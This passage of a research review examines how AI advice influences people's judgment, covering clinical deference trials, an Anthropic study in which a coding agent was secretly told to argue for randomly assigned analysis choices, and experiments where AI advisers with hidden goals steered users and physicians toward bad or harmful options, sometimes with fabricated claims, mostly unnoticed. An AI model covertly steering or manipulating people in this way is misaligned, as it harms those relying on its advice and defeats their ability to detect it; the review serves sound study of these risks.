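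The physicians' attitudes to AI and their views of this system's reliability did not significantly predict how often they gave the drug to either group. If that holds elsewhere, asking professionals whether they trust a system will not show which of them it influences.

### Access to AI and the answer "I don't know"

In medicine or intelligence work, declining to answer is often the right decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI makes people less willing to decline. The 3,132 participants were members of the public recruited online, not professionals. Everyone got the same six trivia questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that written sources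 rarely mention, so that the language model available to participants, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rate their confidence | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
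| 3: reminder of the payment at every question | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appears automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The last experiment resembles search engines and office software that display an AI answer unasked, and the effect was just as large there.

Participants with AI attempted more questions and got fewer right. When no money was at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it, across the experiments that scored accuracy. The AI must therefore have replaced some answers that participants would have gotten right, as well as supplying answers to questions they would have skipped. In the second experiment, unpaid participants without AI had an average confidence of 29.6%, close to the 28% of answers that were correct. With AI, average confidence was 75.9% and 10% of answers were correct.

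Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. They earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost money if they declined, so answering made sense only if they were more likely than not to be right. They asked the AI for help somewhat less often and were right more often, but they still rarely declined. Based on averages from the third experiment, participants lost about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

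Participants could have been delegating sensibly even though the advice was usually wrong, because they had no feedback and no reason to think that the questions were traps. Someone who believes an AI is right 80% of the time should accept its answer, even with money at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that sensible delegation was impossible because the advice was usually wrong. The results show how having an answer available affects people's caution, but not that the people were foolish. Whether access to a usually reliable AI has the same effect is untested.

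The effect could also matter for summaries of trials. A doctor who would otherwise have said she needed to know more about patients over 80 may feel she knows enough after reading a fluent six-sentence summary.

### Good advice that professionals leave unused

Professionals may also ignore advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult cases with their usual resources, either alone or with GPT-4. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so deferring heavily to it would have brought the physicians much closer to its score. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression,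 or asked the model poor questions.

Rosbach and colleagues remark that the pathologists, too, seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessment, whether or not the AI was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten. But it also found clinicians who dismissed alerts, and some whose trust collapsed after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected.

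Interviews also give a mixed picture. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany. Fourteen stressed that clinical decisions remained with the physician. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Three admitted that AI had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. People can report only the influence they notice, so the true number might be higher.

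The largest piece of evidence against heavy deference comes from real clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took a history and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report, and their consultations were 29% shorter when patients had used the chatbot.

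The researchers then tested whether a classifier could tell from a specialist's notes if the patient had used the chatbot. Its F1 score was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, which is close to guessing (*P* = 0.81). Separate comparisons of the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also found no significant difference. Tao and colleagues take this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote.

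The finding is reassuring about wholesale copying, but less reassuring about influence on particular decisions. The advice was not deliberately wrong, and the report and the notes disagreed in only 3% to 6% of cases. They agreed in about two-thirds, and the remaining notes were blank. If a specialist would have reached the chatbot's diagnosis anyway, there is no way to detect whether they followed it.

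The classifier also relies on features that distinguish one group's notes from the other's. If the chatbot moved ten patients from asthma to bronchitis and ten others from bronchitis to asthma, the number of each diagnosis would stay the same, and the two groups' notes could look alike even though 20 patients' diagnoses had changed. A large enough influence that always favoured the same option would be easier to detect this way. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said that the chatbot was useful in their decision-making, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

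### Why wrong answers are a poor stand-in for slant

These trials vary whether the advice is correct, so they measure how much people defer to it. They cannot measure framing, because none of them keeps the facts constant and varies the wording. But framing depends on deference, since an AI's phrasing would hardly matter if radiologists never acted on its suggestions. The mammogram experiment shows that many do act on them, even when the evidence on the screen contradicts them.

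Slant might have a larger effect than planted errors. An alert professional can notice that a wrong BI-RADS category conflicts with the image, or that a wrong diagnosis conflicts with the patient's symptoms. The two summaries of the stroke trial are both consistent with the facts, and expertise is less helpful for rejecting advice of that kind.

Slanted emphasis might also have a smaller effect than wrong advice. Every planted error was an explicit answer that a busy person could copy, while a slanted summary leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. The instructions and flags in the crisis-line experiment suggest that this difference matters. The tilt that JANUS found in models with a goal was also small compared with a plainly wrong diagnosis. There is no principled way to predict the effect of emphasis from the 23-point loss of accuracy that wrong diagnoses caused.

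Researchers could adapt Qazi and colleagues' design to test whether emphasis alone shifts physicians' decisions. They would replace the diagnostic puzzles with judgment calls about whether to treat or wait, and keep every statement in the recommendations true. One group would receive recommendations that emphasize the case for treatment, and the other would receive recommendations that emphasize the case for waiting. Researchers would compare the share of physicians in each group who choose treatment, because they couldn't score judgment calls for accuracy.

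### Designs that slow acceptance

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried to reduce over-reliance by making advice harder to accept without thinking, which they call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), they tested three designs on 199 people. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation at once. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

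*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that used much the same design as Qazi and colleagues' but a newer model, GPT-5.1. All 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations for six patients, with errors planted in those for three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

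The rating was the average verdict of three other language models, so it gave physicians new information about which recommendations were wrong. The improvement may therefore have come more from this second opinion than from slower thinking, but the trial can't separate the two. The distinction matters for slant because models asked to rate accuracy would probably rate both summaries of the stroke trial as accurate, and the doctor might then read the slanted text with less suspicion than if there had been no rating.

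An assistant can also withhold the answer. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes Pip, an assistant built on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 for an experiment on decision-making. One version of Pip was instructed not to tell participants the answer but to get them to reflect more deeply on the problem and their own preferences. That suits judgment calls, which depend on preferences, but questions can also emphasise one consideration over another. "How would she feel about a serious bleed?" and "How would she feel about a stroke?" are both fair prompts for reflection about the 79-year-old, but an assistant that asked only one of them would favour a decision without stating any facts.

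A doctor who learns about a trial from the AI's summary will find it harder to decide before seeing the AI's output. To do so, she would first need the trial's main figures in a plain table.

### Liability for following or overruling the AI

Legal risk could make professionals more or less willing to depart from a recommendation. Malpractice law generally defines negligence as a departure from customary practice, and Sánchez explains that customary practice for medical AI has not settled. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information if she rejects a correct one.

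A doctor who overrules a system's correct answer leaves a record of doing so, which would be awkward to defend in court, so the two risks may not balance in practice. Albright suggests that the Kentucky judges had a similar motive, to share the blame. We can't tell from either argument how often fear of liability changes a medical decision. Sánchez describes a related hypothesis, that AI will lead doctors to order more tests to protect themselves, as untested.

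In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation with reasons beyond the fact that the system produced it, and to write those reasons down.

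That habit would also help investigators find cases in which doctors had followed bad advice, but it would do less to expose slant. A doctor who prescribed the drug after reading the favourable summary of the stroke trial could write that it cut strokes by 40% and that serious bleeding was uncommon. Both reasons are true, and her note would not show that another accurate summary might have led her to write a different one.

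## Analysts working with an agent that favoured randomly chosen options

Researchers can measure an adviser's influence on judgment calls, which planted errors can't do, by randomly choosing which of two defensible options the adviser argues for. If people then tend to choose that option, the adviser must have caused the tendency. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, used this method in a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026.

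The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate a programme's effects from what would have happened anyway. Each analysed a dataset with Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs code and discusses the results. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent does the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions.

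### Five decisions about a farm programme

Participants acted as lead analyst for an invented farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms. The cooperative's board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board was looking for a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Participants had to deliver an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

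On the way they faced four analytical decisions, and the recommendation made a fifth. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | Full membership | Enrolled farms |
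| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

These choices can affect whether the programme passes the board's test. Suppose the advice raises crop yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs by 5%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1% (1.06/1.05), so the programme passes on the first measure and fails on the second. Both measures are reasonable, since a cooperative short of land might prefer the first and one short of cash the second.

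Weighting can have a similar effect. If 80 small farms each produce one unit and gain 6%, while 20 large farms each produce 16 units and gain 1%, the average gain is 5% per farm but 2% when weighted by production.

Levels adjustment compares enrolled farms with other farms after allowing for measured differences, such as size. It gives a wrong estimate if the enrolled farms were better in some unmeasured way. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time, so a lasting advantage cancels out. But farms may join after a bad harvest, and this method would then count their recovery as an effect of the programme.

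The choice of farms involves another trade-off. The board is deciding about all its members, which is a reason to cover them all. But only volunteers have used the service, so an estimate for every farm requires a guess about those that chose not to join.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, separately for each participant and each decision. A hidden system message told the agent which option to argue for in each of the five decisions. According to a German account of the trial, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the message also told the agent to stay honest, to falsify no data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. These limits are stricter than those in JANUS. Participants did not know that their agent had been assigned options to favour.

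### Why a flip rate of 72 points means 86% agreement

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is equivalent to a flip rate of 72 percentage points (*p* < 0.001).

Call the two options A and B. Let *a* be the share of participants who choose A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when it favours B. The flip rate is *a* − *b*. Participants agree with the agent if they choose A in the first case or B in the second, so when the coin produces equal numbers of each lean:

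agreement = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

With a flip rate of 0.72, agreement is 0.5 + 0.36, or 0.86. The popularity of the options cancels out, but only because the leans are balanced, as two invented cases show:

| | Choose A when agent favours A | Choose A when agent favours B | Flip rate | Agreement, balanced leans | Agreement if the agent favours A for 70% of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
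| Options equally popular | 86% | 14% | 72 points | 86% | 86% |
| B more popular | 76% | 4% | 72 points | 86% | 82% |

The flip rate is the better measure of influence because it doesn't depend on how often the agent favours each option, and it corrects for chance matches. If no analyst rejected an option because the agent favoured it, the agent's lean determined 72 of every 100 decisions, and the other 28 would have been the same whichever option it favoured. About half of those 28 matched the lean by chance, which brings total agreement to 86 in 100.

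When the agent argued against a side that participants had already taken, they switched 60% of the time. This was 53 points higher than when the agent agreed with them, so only about 7% switched in that case. The 7% gives an idea of how often people change their minds unprompted. The 60% is probably based on few decisions, though. The agent stated its preference first on 77% of the 200 decisions, so participants spoke first on about 46, and the agent would have opposed them on roughly half of those.

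凤凰网 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate protective effect from any of these factors.

### The recommendation to the board

The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had a much smaller effect, with a flip rate of 17 points (*p* = 0.069), or about 58% agreement by the formula above. With about 25 people assigned to each option, the trial was too small to distinguish no effect from a shift of 30 points.

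Herdağdelen and colleagues also looked for participants who recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as discontinuing a programme they had found to raise productivity by 6%. The agent's lean increased the share who did so by 23 points, but this increase could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.110).

A separate coin flip set the agent's lean on each decision, so the 17 points measure only what the agent added at the last step. By then each analyst already had an estimate above or below the board's threshold, partly because of the four earlier decisions. The 17 points are therefore not evidence that the analysts kept control of the decision the board cared about. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

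An agent could therefore affect a recommendation without mentioning it, by arguing for a measure of yield and a way of weighting farms. The improvement from 61% to 82% amounts to about ten recommendations, so a second group of analysts might give a noticeably different figure. How strongly these choices affect the recommendation also depends on the dataset. If the programme had raised productivity by 15% on every measure, no combination of them would have made it look like a failure.

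### What the analysts noticed

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent its positions. Those who always chose the options it favoured were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

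Participants may have left the agent out because they had to justify their choices, and people usually do that by giving reasons, not by saying who suggested them. The omission need not mean that they were hiding anything or had forgotten where their reasons came from. Some repetition is also inevitable because the arguments are standard. Any trained analyst might defend difference-in-differences by saying that it removes lasting differences between farms. The nearly verbatim passages are harder to explain as coincidence. A useful baseline would be how often analysts without an agent give the same arguments for the same choices.

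An analyst's sense of ownership can also be reasonable, just as someone who accepts a colleague's good argument after thinking it over may fairly call the conclusion her own. But in most cases the same analyst would have defended the opposite choice if the coin flip had led the agent to favour it, and her account would have given no sign of this.

Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Professionals' reports of other influences can also be unreliable. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which estate agents anchored on manipulated listing prices as heavily as students did but, unlike the students, largely denied it. Even if analysts disclose their use of AI, their employer may not learn which decisions it determined.

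### A case for one side, made early

Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", as quoted by KIberblick. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other one. This is selection of arguments rather than facts. Difference-in-differences does remove lasting differences between farms, but an analyst who hears this may not think of the bad harvest unless somebody mentions it.

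On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Because the agent had usually made its proposal first, many of them probably had no opinion for it to overcome. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, though the analysts started from a proposal with reasons rather than just a number.

Another possible explanation is that participants just went along with the agent's choices. Claude Code does the work as well as giving advice. An analyst who agrees with its choice can carry on, while one who disagrees has to say so, wait for new code and check it. In most experiments on advice, accepting and rejecting take the same effort. Someone who went along to save time would later need a justification, and the agent's arguments would be the most readily available. The fact that participants repeated those arguments therefore doesn't prove that anyone found them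 persuasive.

The researchers leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent. The arguments seem to have had some force, given the 60% who abandoned a position they had already taken, but those participants could also have been avoiding a dispute over something that seemed unimportant. Another trial could test this by having some agents carry out the assigned option without arguing for it. If the flip rate stayed near 72 points, the arguments would have contributed little.

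Hearing the opposing case should help an analyst who was persuaded by a one-sided argument, but it would do little for an analyst who never read that argument closely.

### Whether deferring on a toss-up is a mistake

If two options are equally defensible, it seems odd to criticise an analyst for accepting either. She has to choose one, and another 20 minutes of thought might leave her just as undecided. Over-reliance can't be counted here because there were no wrong recommendations to follow. Analysts also defer to supervisors and to the habits of their field, often without saying so.

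This defence works best for choices that are purely technical. Weighting farms by production rather than equally gives large farms more influence over the result, and a cooperative's members might care a good deal about that. They have delegated the calculation to the analyst, but not necessarily the question of whose gains should count for more. If she lets the agent choose the weighting without noticing, nobody with a legitimate claim to decide that question has decided it.

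The defence is also weaker for a series of choices than for one. Each of the four choices was a toss-up, but together they largely predicted whether the board would hear "roll out" or "discontinue".

Reporting the result as if the choice had not mattered seems the clearest mistake. In the invented example, an analyst who tells the board that productivity rose by 1% has chosen a defensible measure. But if she leaves out the other measure, which gives 6%, the board can't tell that its decision depends on whether land or money is scarcer. She may leave it out knowingly, or because the agent never suggested it and she never calculated it. Before signing an analysis, Turner would want to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. An analyst who did that could let the agent choose the main specification and lose very little.

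The participants had less reason to make this effort than analysts do in ordinary work. The cooperative was fictional, so they could not ask its members what they valued, and nobody would lose a service because of their recommendation. Real stakes might make people more careful, but might also make them keener to have a fluent set of reasons ready.

### Fewer serious flaws, and the limits of one task

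Analysts who used the agent lost independence, but the quality of their work improved greatly. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, according to 凤凰网. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Following the agent's lean still left a board with an estimate that some competent analysts would defend, whereas a serious flaw can leave it with one that none would. On these numbers, a cooperative that had to choose should prefer an analyst with the agent to one without it.

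But the count of flaws records only mistakes, so an analysis can pass with four choices that its author never examined.

Agents don't always reduce errors either. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals doing a company's data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but finished less. Participants decided how much to delegate, so weaker analysts, who would have made more errors anyway, may have delegated more. Still, the two results together suggest that the benefit depends on the task and on how people use the agent.

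Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result. The late registration hardly weakens the evidence for the 72-point flip rate, which is too large to come from choosing a favourable analysis. It would matter more for a borderline result, but the two borderline results here were not statistically significant.

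The larger uncertainty is how far the result extends to other work. The trial used one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, and just under a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. An agronomist would probably already have a firm view on yield per hectare and might be harder to sway. Karell made a similar point about well-known historical events.

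The system message also told the agent to advocate for the randomly chosen option, which most organisations don't do. An ordinary agent might mention the other side more often and so have less influence. But it might also make the choice in its code without comment, giving the analyst even less chance to object. It is therefore hard to guess whether an ordinary agent would have more or less influence.

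### One model's preferences across many teams

The coin made different analysts' agents favour different options, but agents in ordinary use are not assigned leans at random. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned leans, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. An agent choosing at random would produce any particular combination in about 3% of runs, because five choices between two options can combine in 32 ways.

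Independent teams are valuable partly because they make different choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts a well-known study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The disagreement showed readers how much the answer depended on the choice of analysis.

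Suppose instead that every team uses an agent with the same default preferences and follows it on 86% of decisions. Two teams would make the same choice on a given decision 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), and on all four analytical decisions about 33% of the time. Teams choosing at random would match on all four about 6% of the time. Real teams share textbooks and habits, so they would match more often than that even without AI, but the agent would still make their results look more independent than they were. Averaging results across more teams tends to cancel out random differences between them, but it would not remove the shared preference.

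For this reason, the researchers warn of false consensus, and 凤凰网 reports that they also see a risk to the independence of AI safety reviews. If several groups assess a model with help from the same agent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. A separate Anthropic post about a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists raises the same concern about whole fields, whose findings could come to reflect AI's "distinctive analytical choices".

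Other work from 2026 suggests that AI analysts are not always so uniform. Bertran and colleagues had four models test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, in 4,946 runs with no human involved. Even among the 3,303 runs that a separate AI auditor accepted as valid, the estimated effects varied widely, and runs on the same data often reached opposite conclusions.

This is compatible with the 91%. Bertran and colleagues used several older models and deliberately varied the prompts, and their analysts made many small choices about variables, missing data and statistical models. Herdağdelen and colleagues recorded five choices by one model on one task. An agent might reliably prefer yield per hectare and still handle missing data differently each time. Variation between runs also helps a team only if it looks at several runs.

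The prompts had a large effect on the model's conclusions. Some told it that the hypothesis was implausible, and others pressed it to find support. Between these extremes, the share of valid runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points on the dataset about television news and by 66 on the one about AI-assisted programming. The most extreme prompt openly encouraged the model to try analyses until one worked, and the auditor rejected 57% of those runs, compared with 23% of runs with a neutral prompt. But the difference in conclusions remained among the runs the auditor accepted, so a reviewer who checks each analysis for validity might not notice that someone had asked for the result.

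Telling an agent what its user believes may have much less effect. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an anti-immigration belief before an analysis. Each agent's average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, whereas human researchers' estimates had shifted toward their own views. The belief changed some of the agents' individual choices, but not in a consistent direction, and the changes in one agent were unrelated to those in the other (*r* = −0.03 across 193 decisions).

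That is reassuring about analysts who reveal their politics to an agent, but an agent that resists its user's views may keep bringing its own default preferences to every team.

### Asking first and arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option. Their trial did not compare these remedies, because every participant had an agent that argued for one side. However, it indirectly indicates what asking first might achieve.

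Some participants had taken a side before the agent argued. Of those, about 93% kept their position when the agent agreed, and 40% kept it when the agent disagreed. The difference of 53 points is the flip rate for these decisions, meaning how much the agent's lean changed the final choice, compared with 72 points overall. If asking participants for their view first had the same effect on everyone, it would reduce the agent's influence by about a quarter.

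Even that may be optimistic, because the participants who took a side unprompted presumably had firmer views than those who didn't. Someone who is asked for an opinion she doesn't have may invent a weak one and drop it at the first objection. However, an agent that asks for a view could also refrain from arguing against it, unlike these agents. The experiments on cognitive forcing are encouraging, but their tasks had correct answers, so the results may not apply to questions of judgment.

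Having the agent argue both sides addresses the mechanism more directly, since it restores the case that the agent left out. The agent could still give the strongest argument for one option and a weak one for the other, but a well-written instruction might help with that, as it did in JANUS.

Users can ask the agent to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner suggests putting this request in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. KIberblick recommends noting one's own inclination before writing the prompt, and recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which the analyst examined. Both suggestions are sensible and take little effort, but neither source reports a test. A direct test would keep the coin flips, assign some participants an agent that asks first and others an agent that argues both sides,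 and measure how far the flip rate falls below 72 points.

In data analysis, an agent can also carry out both options for each decision with little extra work. The four analytical decisions produce 16 combinations, and the analyst could report how many of the 16 estimates exceed the board's threshold. The board would then see that the answer depended on choices it might want to make itself. Bertran and colleagues recommend something similar, treating a conclusion as a distribution over plausible analyses instead of a single result. However, someone still has to list the decisions, and if the agent does this, any choice it leaves out will be missing from all 16 analyses.

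## Advisers with a hidden goal and whether people notice

The agent in Anthropic's trial argued honestly for options that a competent analyst could defend, and no analyst suspected it was arguing for an assigned side. Other experiments have used advisers that work against the people they advise, and this should be easier to notice.

### A hidden score for bad advice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make three everyday decisions each. Some decided on purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others decided how to handle emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend or criticism at work. *PNAS* published the research in September 2026.

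The researchers gave every decision four options and designed one to be the best. For the purchases, the other three were a product that didn't exist, one that cost more than the stated budget, and one that had a low price but required a subscription. Participants rated each option from 1 to 10, discussed the decision with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. The neutral adviser had instructions to help. A second had a hidden goal, scored at 100 points if the participant ended up preferring one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best. A third had the same goal and a list of influence tactics from psychology, including charm, guilt and urgency.

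| | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
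| Emotional problems: called the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

These figures come from the results section of the 2025 version. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% instead of 28.3% and 61.4%, but the published effect size of 0.68 fits only the results-section figures. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that in the journal version, the hidden goal raised preference for the worse option by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems, and multiplied the odds by about five to eight.

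The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) wrongly presents a change in odds as a change in frequency when it reports that participants chose unfavourable options five to eight times more often. A rise from 20% to 58%, for example, multiplies the odds by 5.5 but the frequency by only 2.9.

Every group had an adviser, so the differences between groups in the table combine the harm from steering with the loss of good advice. The neutral adviser moved nearly a third of purchase decisions to the best option, and the other two advisers rarely did this.

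Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to influence people, because giving the adviser a list of tactics as well made almost no difference. But even without the list, the adviser had instructions to consider the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. A company that only asks its model for more enrolments, as in JANUS, gives it much less encouragement to influence users.

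### False claims in the advice

This experiment measures the combined influence of true and false statements. An adviser that recommends a product that doesn't exist misleads the buyer about facts as well as emphasis. The researchers also classified the replies of the adviser with tactics and found fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. If the fabrications were spread at random, a conversation with ten replies about a purchase would have about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.961¹⁰).

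Most replies did not fabricate anything, and the most common tactic was to make the user feel good. True or harmless remarks may therefore have strongly influenced participants' choices, but we can't tell from the experiment how much. The participants were also not professionals, and they were choosing for a hypothetical person. Someone spending her own money might examine a tracker with no reviews more carefully.

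Professionals do not seem much safer from this kind of adviser. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians with expertise in neurocritical care made decisions about cases in that field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of secret instructions, one to steer them toward options that an expert panel had defined as correct and the other toward options the panel had defined as harmful.

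In a total of 2,485 decisions, the harmful share rose from 2% with the well-meaning instructions to 49% with the harmful ones, and the correct share fell from 83% to 25%. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. As with the purchases, the options had an agreed ranking. A model would probably have to misstate something to make a harmful treatment look right, so the 47-point rise can't be used to estimate how much slant alone could shift a judgment call.

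### Why a helpful rating says so little

The percentages in Sabour and colleagues' results imply that 126 of the 154 people with a steering adviser called it helpful (82%), as did 73 of the 79 people with the neutral one (92%). If half of all advisers were steering their users, an investigator who learned that a user found her adviser helpful should lower the probability that it was steering her from 50% to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.92), or 47%. The investigator would therefore learn almost nothing from a satisfaction survey with these results about whether any one adviser was steering its user.

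By the same calculation, a user saying they did not find the adviser helpful would be more informative, raising the probability to about 70%. But fewer than one in five people with a steering adviser gave that answer.

Some participants mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked. For purchases, 13.2% did so when the adviser had only the hidden goal and 28.9% when it also used the tactics, compared with none when the adviser was neutral. For emotional problems, the shares were 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5%. More people might have voiced suspicion if asked directly. The tactics may have made the purchase adviser's motive easier to spot, but the difference is 11 people against 5, which could be chance. If it is real, a company that wanted to steer customers unnoticed would do better to leave out the tactics, since they added almost nothing to the steering.

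Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering, so even those who noticed something unusual seldom attributed it to a hidden goal.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, also found that people had difficulty telling honest error from intent to mislead. Participants discussed five questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge with an AI instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In one experiment, some participants learned after each of the first four conversations that the AI had been wrong. When they later rated explanations for its errors on a seven-point scale, they gave honest mistakes 5.7 and deliberate instructions to mislead, the true explanation,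 5.9. A person who mistakes deliberate steering for honest error may keep trusting the same adviser on subjects where it seems competent.

Noticing errors also did little to change behaviour without feedback. In a second experiment, participants did not receive the correct answers. They rated the AI that had always been wrong as incorrect more often than the one that had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7). On the last question, where the AI always disagreed with them, 89% still adopted the unreliable AI's answer, compared with 90% for the reliable AI.

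A third experiment randomly assigned whether participants got feedback, and ended with a question they had already answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, 67% abandoned the right answer after advice from the reliable AI, compared with 21% after advice from the unreliable one. Without feedback, 38% and 48% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Professionals can't get this kind of feedback on judgment calls.

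People can resist some falsehoods. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and told them that their partner's input might not be helpful. The quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 89% of questions when it argued for the right answer and 46% when it argued for the wrong one. Its influence weakened as the quiz went on.

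But resistance seems to depend on knowing enough to spot a contradiction. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point more among people who were 50% confident. Even a confident reader will find nothing in a slanted but accurate summary that contradicts what she knows.

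### Misleading statements without false ones

Jones and colleagues also looked for persuaders who misled people without saying anything false. They used a language model, GPT-5.5, to label all 3,563 conversations, including some in which the persuader was another participant. Misleading statements, which were true but pointed toward the wrong answer, appeared in 37% of the conversations with AI persuaders, and false statements appeared in 51%. Across all the conversations, only 51 (1.4%) contained misleading statements but no false ones.

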